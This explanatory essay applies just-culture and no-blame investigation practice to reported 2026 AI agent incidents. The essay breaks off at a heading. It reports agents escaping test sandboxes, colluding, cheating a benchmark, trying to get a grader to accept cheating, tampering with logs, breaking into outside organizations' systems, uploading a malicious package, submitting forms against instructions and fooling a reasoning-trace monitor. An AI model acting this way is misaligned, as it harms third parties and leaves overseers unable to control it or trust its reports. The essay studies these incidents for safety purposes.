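# Just culture and no-blame investigation when the failing agent is an AI

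## How just culture and no-blame investigation work

Just culture is a rule for responding to failure in dangerous work. An airline or hospital that follows it does not punish staff for honest errors or for the ordinary risk-taking that develops in daily routine, but it can still punish reckless or deliberate violations. No-blame investigation is a separate practice, an inquiry that aims only to prevent a recurrence and leaves fault and liability to other bodies. Both address the problem that the person who made a mistake often knows the most about it, but has good reason to keep quiet if speaking brings a penalty.

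Icsi's *Just and fair culture* (2026), a short guide from a French institute for industrial safety, traces the idea to aviation, where the United States set up a voluntary incident reporting scheme in 1976. In the 1980s and 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason argued that too many inquiries stopped once they had found an immediate culprit, without examining management or working conditions. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, then introduced the term "just culture". *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, reprints the definition in the organization's manifesto. Under that definition, front-line staff are not punished for acts that match their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violation and destructive acts are not protected.

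These practices developed around people. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or the means to run code. When an agent deletes the wrong files or enters a system without permission, investigators must ask, as a hospital does after a bad transfusion, whether it was a slip, a shortcut or a knowing violation, and what difference the answer makes. Just culture applies as usual to the employees of the developer, which trains the model, and of the deployer, which puts it to use. One company may do both. Whether just culture can sensibly apply to the agent itself depends on what those three categories mean and on what sparing someone from blame achieves.

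### Three kinds of conduct

Marx (2001) worked through three blood transfusion cases in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a primer for hospital executives. The cases are easy to compare because the workplace stays the same while the conduct changes.

In the mildest case, a technologist goes to the refrigerator for two units of the patient's own blood, stored in advance. A colleague interrupts her with a question about another problem. A few minutes later she remembers the blood type but not the special source, and takes two units from other donors. A second technologist sees a computer warning and catches the mix-up before the blood reaches the patient. The first technologist made an honest error. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, a guide from the US patient-safety organization ECRI, describes such error as an unintentional failure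 of perception, thought or action. The manager responds by consoling the technologist and repairing the system. Marx suggests making staff confirm the computer order again after any interruption, much as pilots repeat an interrupted checklist.

In the next case, a newly hired phlebotomist (a person who draws blood) chooses to break a rule. She is taking samples early in the morning, and the bright lights annoy her patient. Hospital rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she has already checked the patient's identity and is carrying only one set of tubes, so she turns off the lights and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse there puts down an unlabeled tube from another patient. The phlebotomist mistakes it for one of her own that has rolled away, and labels it with her patient's name. The laboratory matches blood to the wrong sample, and her patient has a moderately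 severe reaction to the transfusion.

The phlebotomist's shortcut is at-risk behavior because she chose it but either did not recognize the danger or wrongly thought it justified. According to ECRI, such shortcuts spread because the reward, usually saved time, is immediate, while the harm is remote and may never come. As a result, experienced staff are often the least likely to notice the risk they are taking. The hospital responds by coaching her, which means talking with her about the danger and the reasons for the shortcut. Reciting the rule achieves little because she already knew it. The hospital also removes whatever made the shortcut attractive, for instance by printing labels at the bedside.

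The most serious case involves a laboratory where two technologists must check each unit of blood before it leaves. One is at dinner, and the other dislikes and avoids the only other person on shift, a supervisor. So she skips the second check and forges her absent colleague's initials. The blood happens to be correct and the patient is unharmed. Her conduct is reckless because she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the response is discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal.

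The forger hurt nobody, while the well-meaning phlebotomist, who was less culpable, injured a patient. Marx describes a Texas hospital that, until shortly before 2001, assigned 5 points to a medication error that did no harm and 70 to one that caused a death. A score above 55 could lead to dismissal. An intoxicated nurse whose error did no harm could therefore keep her job, while a careful nurse whose error killed a patient could lose his. In PSNet's interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx said that a reckless person should face the same action whether or not anyone came to harm.

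The categories differ in whether the person was aware of the risk. The phlebotomist and the forger both knew they were breaking a rule, so that knowledge does not separate the categories either. A finding about the individual does not end the investigation. UMMS (2020), a Maryland hospital group, gives its managers a flow chart in which every branch, including the one for reckless behavior, ends with an instruction to look for system failure as well.

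### How Reason and Marx sort a case

Reason turned the sorting into a chart of questions to be answered in sequence. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a Global Aviation Information Network guide by airline, air traffic and regulatory specialists, reproduces the chart. An investigator works through it separately for each unsafe act, since an accident usually involves several.

1. Did the person intend the act, and did the person also intend its consequences? If both, the matter is sabotage or something like it, and probably belongs outside the company.
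2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or a drug known to impair performance? A medical reason mitigates this; recreational use does not.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, the investigator examines the procedures. Where they were available, workable, intelligible and correct, the finding is a possible reckless violation. Where they were not, the system induced the violation.
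4. Could someone else, equally competent, comparably qualified and well motivated, have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before calling the error possibly negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not prove culpability, but it may point to a need for training or counseling. Without one, the error is simply blameless.

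Much of the judgment about blame depends on the substitution test, which peers answer. In one version that the *Roadmap* quotes, the investigator asks a colleague from the same area of work whether they would have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked in real time. If the colleague says "probably not", blame serves no useful purpose. Asking how events looked in real time guards against hindsight. Braun (2026) points out in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure* that an investigator who knows the ending can pick out the one decisive piece of data, which on the day lay among a great many others. The technologist who forgot half of an interrupted order passes the test easily.

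Reason later added a foresight test before the substitution test. Investigators first check whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognize as making a dangerous error more likely, such as working while exhausted after a double shift or using equipment known to be substandard. If so, the person may be culpable, though the substitution test still applies. Network Rail's *A guide to using the fair culture flowchart*, written for the British railways, applies the same ideas in four successive tests (deliberate harm, foresight, substitution, personal history) and lets investigators reassess the case if new facts appear.

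Marx instead began by asking what discipline should respond to. He rejected outcomes for the reason already given. Rules are a better guide but still a poor one. At one US airline, over half of all maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations had become normal practice without anyone noticing that the danger had grown. If an employer punishes every such violation, staff will say they followed the procedure even when they didn't. Some violations are also correct, such as when a nurse must depart from a policy to save a patient. Marx therefore based discipline on risk, and his test is whether the person knew of the danger and disregarded it.

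Negligence falls awkwardly in the middle of this scheme because the person did not see the risk but should have. Marx drew on the legal literature for arguments for and against punishing it. The argument for punishment, from the commentary on the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, is that the prospect of it gives people another reason to take care before they act. The argument against is that someone unaware of a danger is not blameworthy and cannot be deterred. Marx favored letting negligent employees report safely and pointed to large reductions in accidents in aviation and industry, though he gave no figures for them. In his later three-part scheme, most negligence counts as at-risk behavior.

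The two methods can disagree. The phlebotomist knowingly broke a procedure that was available and intelligible, and if it was also workable, her act is a possible reckless violation under Reason's third question. Marx found no recklessness because the phlebotomist saw no significant danger in labeling at the nurses' station. The *Roadmap* narrows the gap by having the investigator ask whether the violation had become local practice, but the methods still rely on different evidence. An investigator can answer Reason's third question largely by examining the procedure, whereas answering Marx's depends heavily on the actor's willingness to say what they were aware of.

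### Investigation as a separate institution

Neither method establishes why an accident happened. Aviation gives that task to a separate body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for these investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. According to ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents. The clause continues, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

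ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) expressly allows judicial or administrative proceedings that apportion blame, but requires that they stay separate from the safety investigation. A prosecutor may charge a pilot in a separate proceeding while investigators are still examining the wreckage.

American law also limits the use of accident reports in court. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a Board report on an accident in a civil action for damages over a matter that the report mentions. Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause and which the statute excludes, from the factual report of the investigator's findings. An injured passenger can therefore still sue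 and prove what happened, but may not present the Board's conclusion to the jury. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, which Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, but the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

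Because accidents are rare, most of the events an airline could learn from are near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports of these from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the reports go to NASA as a third party rather than to the FAA, which enforces the rules. The FAA had earlier tried to run a similar program itself for about a year, without result. It now pays for ASRS and offers limited immunity "as an incentive to report incidents".

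FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, its page for drone operators, lists the terms. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
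- the person can prove that a written report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the person knew or should have known of it.

Confidentiality also has limits. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached, and advises people not to send them. A reporter can also lose the waiver for conduct that was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which the NTSB, acting as an appeal body, upheld a judge's finding that an airman's conduct was neither, so the waiver did not cover him. At-risk behavior is close to this middle category. A manager who follows just culture would coach someone who took a shortcut in good faith, while the FAA could fine the same person. Some people now propose similar legal promises, called safe harbors, for AI companies that report incidents.

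Just culture and no-blame investigation serve different purposes after the same event. In the case of the mislabeled tube, a safety investigator would describe the shared desk, the unlabeled sample lying on it and the lack of bedside labels, without judging whether the phlebotomist was negligent. Her manager would use just culture to decide what happens to her. Each process depends on the other. Few witnesses would talk willingly to the investigator if the manager dismissed everyone who erred, and the manager's leniency would do little for someone who still faced a lawsuit because the investigator's report had accused them. Software engineers keep a similar separation in their "blameless postmortems", the written reviews that follow an outage.

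The term "no-blame" can be misleading because it describes both a kind of culture and a kind of investigation. In his foreword to the *Roadmap*, Reason criticized the "no-blame culture" of the 1990s because it failed to confront people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. He meant organizations that never hold anyone to account, so his criticism does not apply to an inquiry that leaves blame to somebody else.

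### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, doubts that organizations can rely on this sorting as much as they do. In a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, extracted in O'Reilly's *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, he writes that many organizations hope to build a just culture by applying a formula, and that the three categories reassure them much as matching symptoms to a disease would. But the categories depend on assumptions about other people's intentions, consciousness and choices, and Dekker calls such judgments "only apparently simple". Recklessness can't be observed directly, so someone with authority has to infer it, usually after the event and knowing the outcome. Dekker therefore cares more about who draws the line between the categories than about where it falls.

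People who use the categories provide a good deal of evidence for his view. ECRI reports that hospital leaders who can recite the definitions still have personnel policies that treat every knowing violation as reckless. Marx told PSNet that staff judge the same failure to wash hands very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse is responsible. The number of categories has also changed. Patient Safety Solutions counts four in Marx's 2001 primer and five in his 2019 summary, with the familiar three in between. Tony Licu, who heads a safety unit at EUROCONTROL, complains in its magazine that "we invent flow diagrams and substitution tests" to answer a question that is really about treating people decently.

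Marx had already conceded much of this in the 2007 interview, where he said that the local culture, not a consultant, determines what counts as reckless. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for entering an operating room without scrubbing, but colleagues accept that the same surgeon may clean his hands only about half the time on ward rounds. A hospital can change the standard by declaring an omission reckless, but only if it then acts on the declaration, because employees will soon test it. Reason likewise held that an organization must first negotiate the standard with its staff and then decide unclear cases one by one. Citing general indications from aviation organizations, he added that only about 10 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events are judged culpable.

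That figure cannot settle the dispute, because the organizations that supplied it had drawn the line themselves. The reply's practical argument is stronger. An employer who drops the categories will still punish some people and spare others, and employees will then have no published test to appeal to. This is a reason to have a line, but not a reason to trust everyone who might apply it. A manager who approved an unworkable procedure has an interest in finding that the worker below was reckless, and a flow chart does not remove that interest. Dekker's question matters most where the people who sort the conduct also created the conditions for it.

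### What protection from blame is for

Sparing people from blame does four separate jobs, and arguments for just culture tend to run them together.

One purpose of protection is to keep witnesses talking. Marx cites testimony to Congress by the Harvard physician Lucian Leape that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 percent of major errors. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed fifteen laboratory workers, twelve of whom said that people in their organizations reported only serious incidents. Their reasons included blame, stigma and fear of losing the job, but also dislike of paperwork. One worker described a colleague who got drops from a burst vial of HIV samples in the eyes but hesitated to tell the supervisor for fear of a scolding. The study is small, drew its participants from the researcher's own contacts and has not been peer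 reviewed, so it illustrates how fear can suppress reporting but is weak evidence of how often it does. Marx observes that staff first report broken equipment, because equipment cannot retaliate, then one another's errors, then their own errors, and finally their own violations. Protection can help in this way only if a witness knows something useful and would withhold it when facing a penalty.

Fairness is a separate reason for limiting punishment. Even if fear of punishment silenced nobody, it would be wrong to dismiss a technologist for a lapse that any of her colleagues might have had, or to ruin one nurse and excuse another when they differed only in luck. The substitution test and the refusal to judge by outcome both help prevent this unfairness. EUROCONTROL's manifesto goes further and makes support for the people involved the first priority after an accident, because the experience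 can traumatize them. All of this assumes that whoever made the error can be wronged by punishment.

Just culture also keeps punishment for reckless conduct, because the threat of a penalty can deter only an actor who takes it into account before acting. Marx argues that punishment works on people who consciously disregard a risk but has little or no effect on those who never meant to err. A blanket amnesty would also lack credibility with the workforce, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. However, the threat of dismissal that may stop a technologist from forging initials also gives her every reason to deny having done so. Marx therefore asks executives to balance communication against deterrence.

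The remaining job is to turn the inquiry toward the system. Braun advises engineers to ask what is responsible, not who. If investigators accept a culprit as an explanation, they can stop once they find one, and the next person on shift works under the same conditions that produced the error. Annex 13 guards against this through the investigators' terms of reference, and the Maryland flow chart does so by ending every branch with a check for system failure. This job depends far less than the others on the state of mind of the person who erred. For example, the hospital would have needed labels at the bedside even if the phlebotomist had confessed at once and been fired.

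## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the human decisions behind them

Before classifying what an AI agent did, an investigator needs to know what people asked it to do, which limits they gave it, what they told it about its surroundings, which barrier was missing, who noticed and when, and what the company named as the cause. The manager needed the same kind of information before judging the phlebotomist's shortcut.

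In April 2026 an agent deleted a database at the software company PocketOS, and in June an OpenAI agent was active in the portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Between July and October, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four further events, and outside investigators, police and government officials added their own accounts. All four events happened while the companies were testing their models, so the developer was also the deployer.

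### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running several models as agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

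Companies often reduce safeguards for such tests, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a practice target if it refuses to try. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives accurate measurement as the reason. It adds that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this kind of incident because they favor models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times.

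OpenAI had designed controls to keep the models off the internet. The models got around them, communicated through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A technical control shows what the company intended, but it is not an instruction. An investigator would have to examine the wording of the prompts separately to establish whether the agents also disregarded instructions.

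*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

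According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a "universal cheat" for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days on a coordinated effort to make the scorer, the program that grades the results, accept their cheating, which included attempts to tamper with logs. At least one agent took no part and wrote that another agent's conduct looked malicious.

These findings correct an early press account. On July 29 Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing an answer key. An agent that tries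 to get a false result past a grader understands its task differently from one that merely looks for the answer in the wrong place.

It also matters whether every task could be solved as intended. If some could not, there was no permitted way to pass them, and part of the pressure to find another way came from the people who set those tasks.

Other human decisions came earlier. CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI* that the behavior had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the same technical report, described how OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

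OpenAI also addresses the missing barrier in its technical report, stating that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Its plan includes tighter network restrictions, monitoring of the models' reasoning traces, changes to training and a centralized process for responding to incidents. OpenAI attributed the incident as much to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers want) as to a failure of security.

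The outside investigators saw less of these earlier decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, and Greenblatt also says OpenAI set that period. The web version of the full report gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods begin weeks after the behavior first appeared. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they were investigating the agents' conduct, so the public depends largely on OpenAI for an account of what its staff knew in May and June.

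### Anthropic's models in three organizations' systems

After OpenAI first described the Hugging Face incident publicly on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. This happened in six test runs, four of them against the same organization.

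Each model had been playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it.

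The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if they had been told which systems were part of the exercise. A realistic target was not a clear warning either, because designers of these exercises commonly include lifelike detail.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

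- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target but found a real company of the same name. In all four runs its reasoning trace eventually acknowledged that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must nevertheless belong to the exercise, and in none did it stop on discovering that the system was real. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
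- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of software written in Python. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the system's calendar read 2026, and never revisited that conclusion. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
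- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run it treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped without anyone telling it to.

Fortune (2026) wrote on July 31 that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says the environment had open internet access, so the models did not need to break out. The company also reports that the models used only basic techniques against the outside organizations and did not deliberately try to escape the test. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out.

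Anthropic lists several barriers that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Nobody checked every path to the internet before the tests began or monitored the logs during them. Both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. The models also ran without the classifiers that screen for misuse in Anthropic's public products.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

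In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test. By the company's account, the models acted on a false belief that Anthropic had given them. It cited the practice of blameless postmortems and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

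Six weeks later, in an alignment assessment dated September 9, Anthropic revised its view of the models. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two faults in the models' conduct. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was what Anthropic called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Unlike the just-culture definition of recklessness, this one can apply without evidence that the model was aware of the risk.

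The revision is based largely on experiments in which investigators altered the evidence shown to a model, then reran it from chosen points in the original transcript to see whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but attacked much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

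The investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system. When the investigators questioned the model about possible harm, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Measurements of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

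The findings on the other two models were different. When investigators reran the research model, it usually carried on with the attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had accepted that its target was real but had almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack. It went ahead far less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic's September summary also describes more serious damage than the July report did, stating that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

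Reruns show what a model tends to do in a given situation, which is more than investigators can usually learn about a person, but they do not directly show what happened in the original run. Anthropic is also examining its own product, though it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The experiments nevertheless undermine the simple version of the July account, in which a false statement in the prompt was enough to explain everything that followed. The statement was still false, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly cut off.

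The company then built a simulated copy of the exercise and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

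It also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. The classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three. A new monitor that reads reasoning traces afterward would have missed Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real also misled the monitor. An investigator who relied on the trace alone could make the same mistake.

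### The homicide tip and the visa forms

The events Anthropic disclosed in October were much less serious. They occurred during the company's internal use of Claude and during tests, in some of which it had allowed models onto real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real sites, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-reading tool. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, quotes the company's term for most of this behavior, "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as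 given.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set the model to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved homicide and included a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. The site flagged the message as spam, and it never reached investigators.

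Press accounts disagree on whether the model broke its instructions. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported in *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* that it did, citing orders not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data. Search Engine Journal, which follows Anthropic's report closely, notes that the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the same and adds that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive.

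According to the fuller accounts, the model broke no explicit rule against sending a form, but it did have a general warning about harmful submissions. The model was left to decide whether that warning covered a made-up tip to homicide detectives. A person would probably know the answer without a rule, which is one reason nobody may have thought to write one.

Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* suggested that the chatbot had tried to blow the whistle. Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that the model appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task", according to CBS News, as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The company says further analysis may change this view. That caution is justified after its September revision, because this view is also an inference from a transcript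 about what a model was trying to do.

Anthropic's automated process could submit text to forms on live sites chosen at random, and the company had no safeguard to block a submission before it was sent. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the company told police that it had ended the process and added a validation step for future tests.

Less is certain about the visa forms. A State Department official counted 19 applications for nonimmigrant visas in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic's report describes two different cases involving government forms but does not name the agencies. In one, an unreleased research model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the form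 on the real site instead. In the other, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission, but the model submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page.

The 20 applications cannot be confidently matched to either description. An investigator would need to know which one applies, because only the second involved an explicit instruction to stop. In both cases, the model had access to a live government form although its task called only for practice, and no technical block prevented it from submitting the form once filled in.

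### Who noticed, and when

In ordinary workplaces the person who erred is often the first to know, but others discovered these events, usually much later. The table includes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered after its July report.

| Event | When the agents acted | Who discovered it | When the affected party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, which disclosed an attack on July 16; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 | From its own detection |
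| Three organizations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 24 | Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and at first could reach only two |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | By September 9 |
| Homicide tip | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic, on September 28 | October 7 |
| Visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic, in late September 2026 | October 8 |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself, and it did so before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's internal investigation found compromised credentials, and when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

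The two organizations that Anthropic first reached in July had noticed nothing. Philadelphia's spam filter caught the tip, and the police did not know of it until Anthropic told them 81 days after it was sent. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and notified the department nine days later. The department called the overall delay unacceptable.

People and software found the incidents by going back through transcripts, and how much they found depended on how they searched. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs. That review missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and the fourth break-in was in that set. The company came across the set only while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found no further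 case as serious as the four. The company found the October incidents later, when it began looking for less serious behavior wherever Claude could have reached the internet, including tests where it had deliberately given models access.

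## Whether an AI system can be at fault

In September Anthropic described some of its models' conduct as reckless, which sounds like a finding of fault. Nobody disputes that the models caused the break-ins. In *What's my role?*, a study of safety-critical AI, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) distinguish this causal responsibility from three other kinds. Role responsibility covers the duties attached to a job. Legal responsibility exposes someone to compensation claims, court orders or punishment, and moral responsibility makes someone deserve blame or praise. On their account, causing a harm is generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. An icy road, for example, helps to cause a crash but deserves no blame. People disagree about whether an AI agent is more like the road or the driver.

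### AI as a tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he said he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His example was a hammer, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). A hammer makes no choices, so the person who swings it is at fault for anything wrong with the blow.

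Ferguson has not always favored action against AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that two years earlier Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for deception that other people might commit with it. The two positions are consistent if the user of a tool is responsible for what it is used to do, because Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves.

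*The 'War Games' Problem*, by a technology law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, makes a more careful version of the case. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game, and a military computer keeps pursuing the goal of winning a nuclear war. The article argues that developers who do not specify the limits of what software may do should not be surprised when it pursues every possible option to reach its goal. Computer scientists have known this for decades. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly advises clients that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious, since it may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorized scope.

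This argument is stronger than the comparison with a hammer because it is consistent with an agent surprising the people who run it. A plumber cannot predict which joint in an old system will leak under pressure, but knows that a weak one probably will, and would be foolish to blame the water. Similarly, a developer may be able to predict that an agent will look for a route without knowing which one it will take.

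### Whether the agents were following instructions

Ferguson also claimed that companies have sometimes described their systems as acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems were carrying out instructions they had been given. The published investigations only partly support this claim.

Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests come closest to his description, because the models were assigned to attack and the prompt set no limit on where to look. But nobody told Claude Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package in a public registry, or Claude Opus 4.7 to carry on after it acknowledged in its reasoning trace that the target was a real company.

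The Hugging Face attack fits his description poorly. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the attack was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests and hide it. An instruction to do well on a test includes an instruction to hide cheating only if it permits anything that raises the score. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading developer directed or even suggested the hacks.

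One of the cases involving government forms directly contradicts Ferguson. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not obeying instructions when it submitted a form, because Anthropic had told it not to, though this may have been an honest error.

Giving an agent a goal is different from telling it how to achieve that goal. A delivery company that tells a driver to arrive by noon has not told him to run red lights, though it may well be responsible for setting a schedule he could not meet otherwise. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, depends on this difference. An agent can exceed its authority in a way that a simple tool such as a hammer cannot. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using agency law to work out who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its actual or implied authority, but cautions against treating AI systems as human.

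Ferguson's conclusion about liability holds even without his factual claim. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offers a better comparison in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), an Associated Press story. A tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even though the owner never intended it. Nelson was unsure whether he would call the models tigers without locks. Still, the comparison leaves responsibility with people even when an agent does something nobody asked for. Anyone who thinks an AI agent can be at fault has to show how it differs from the tiger.

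### Conditions for fault

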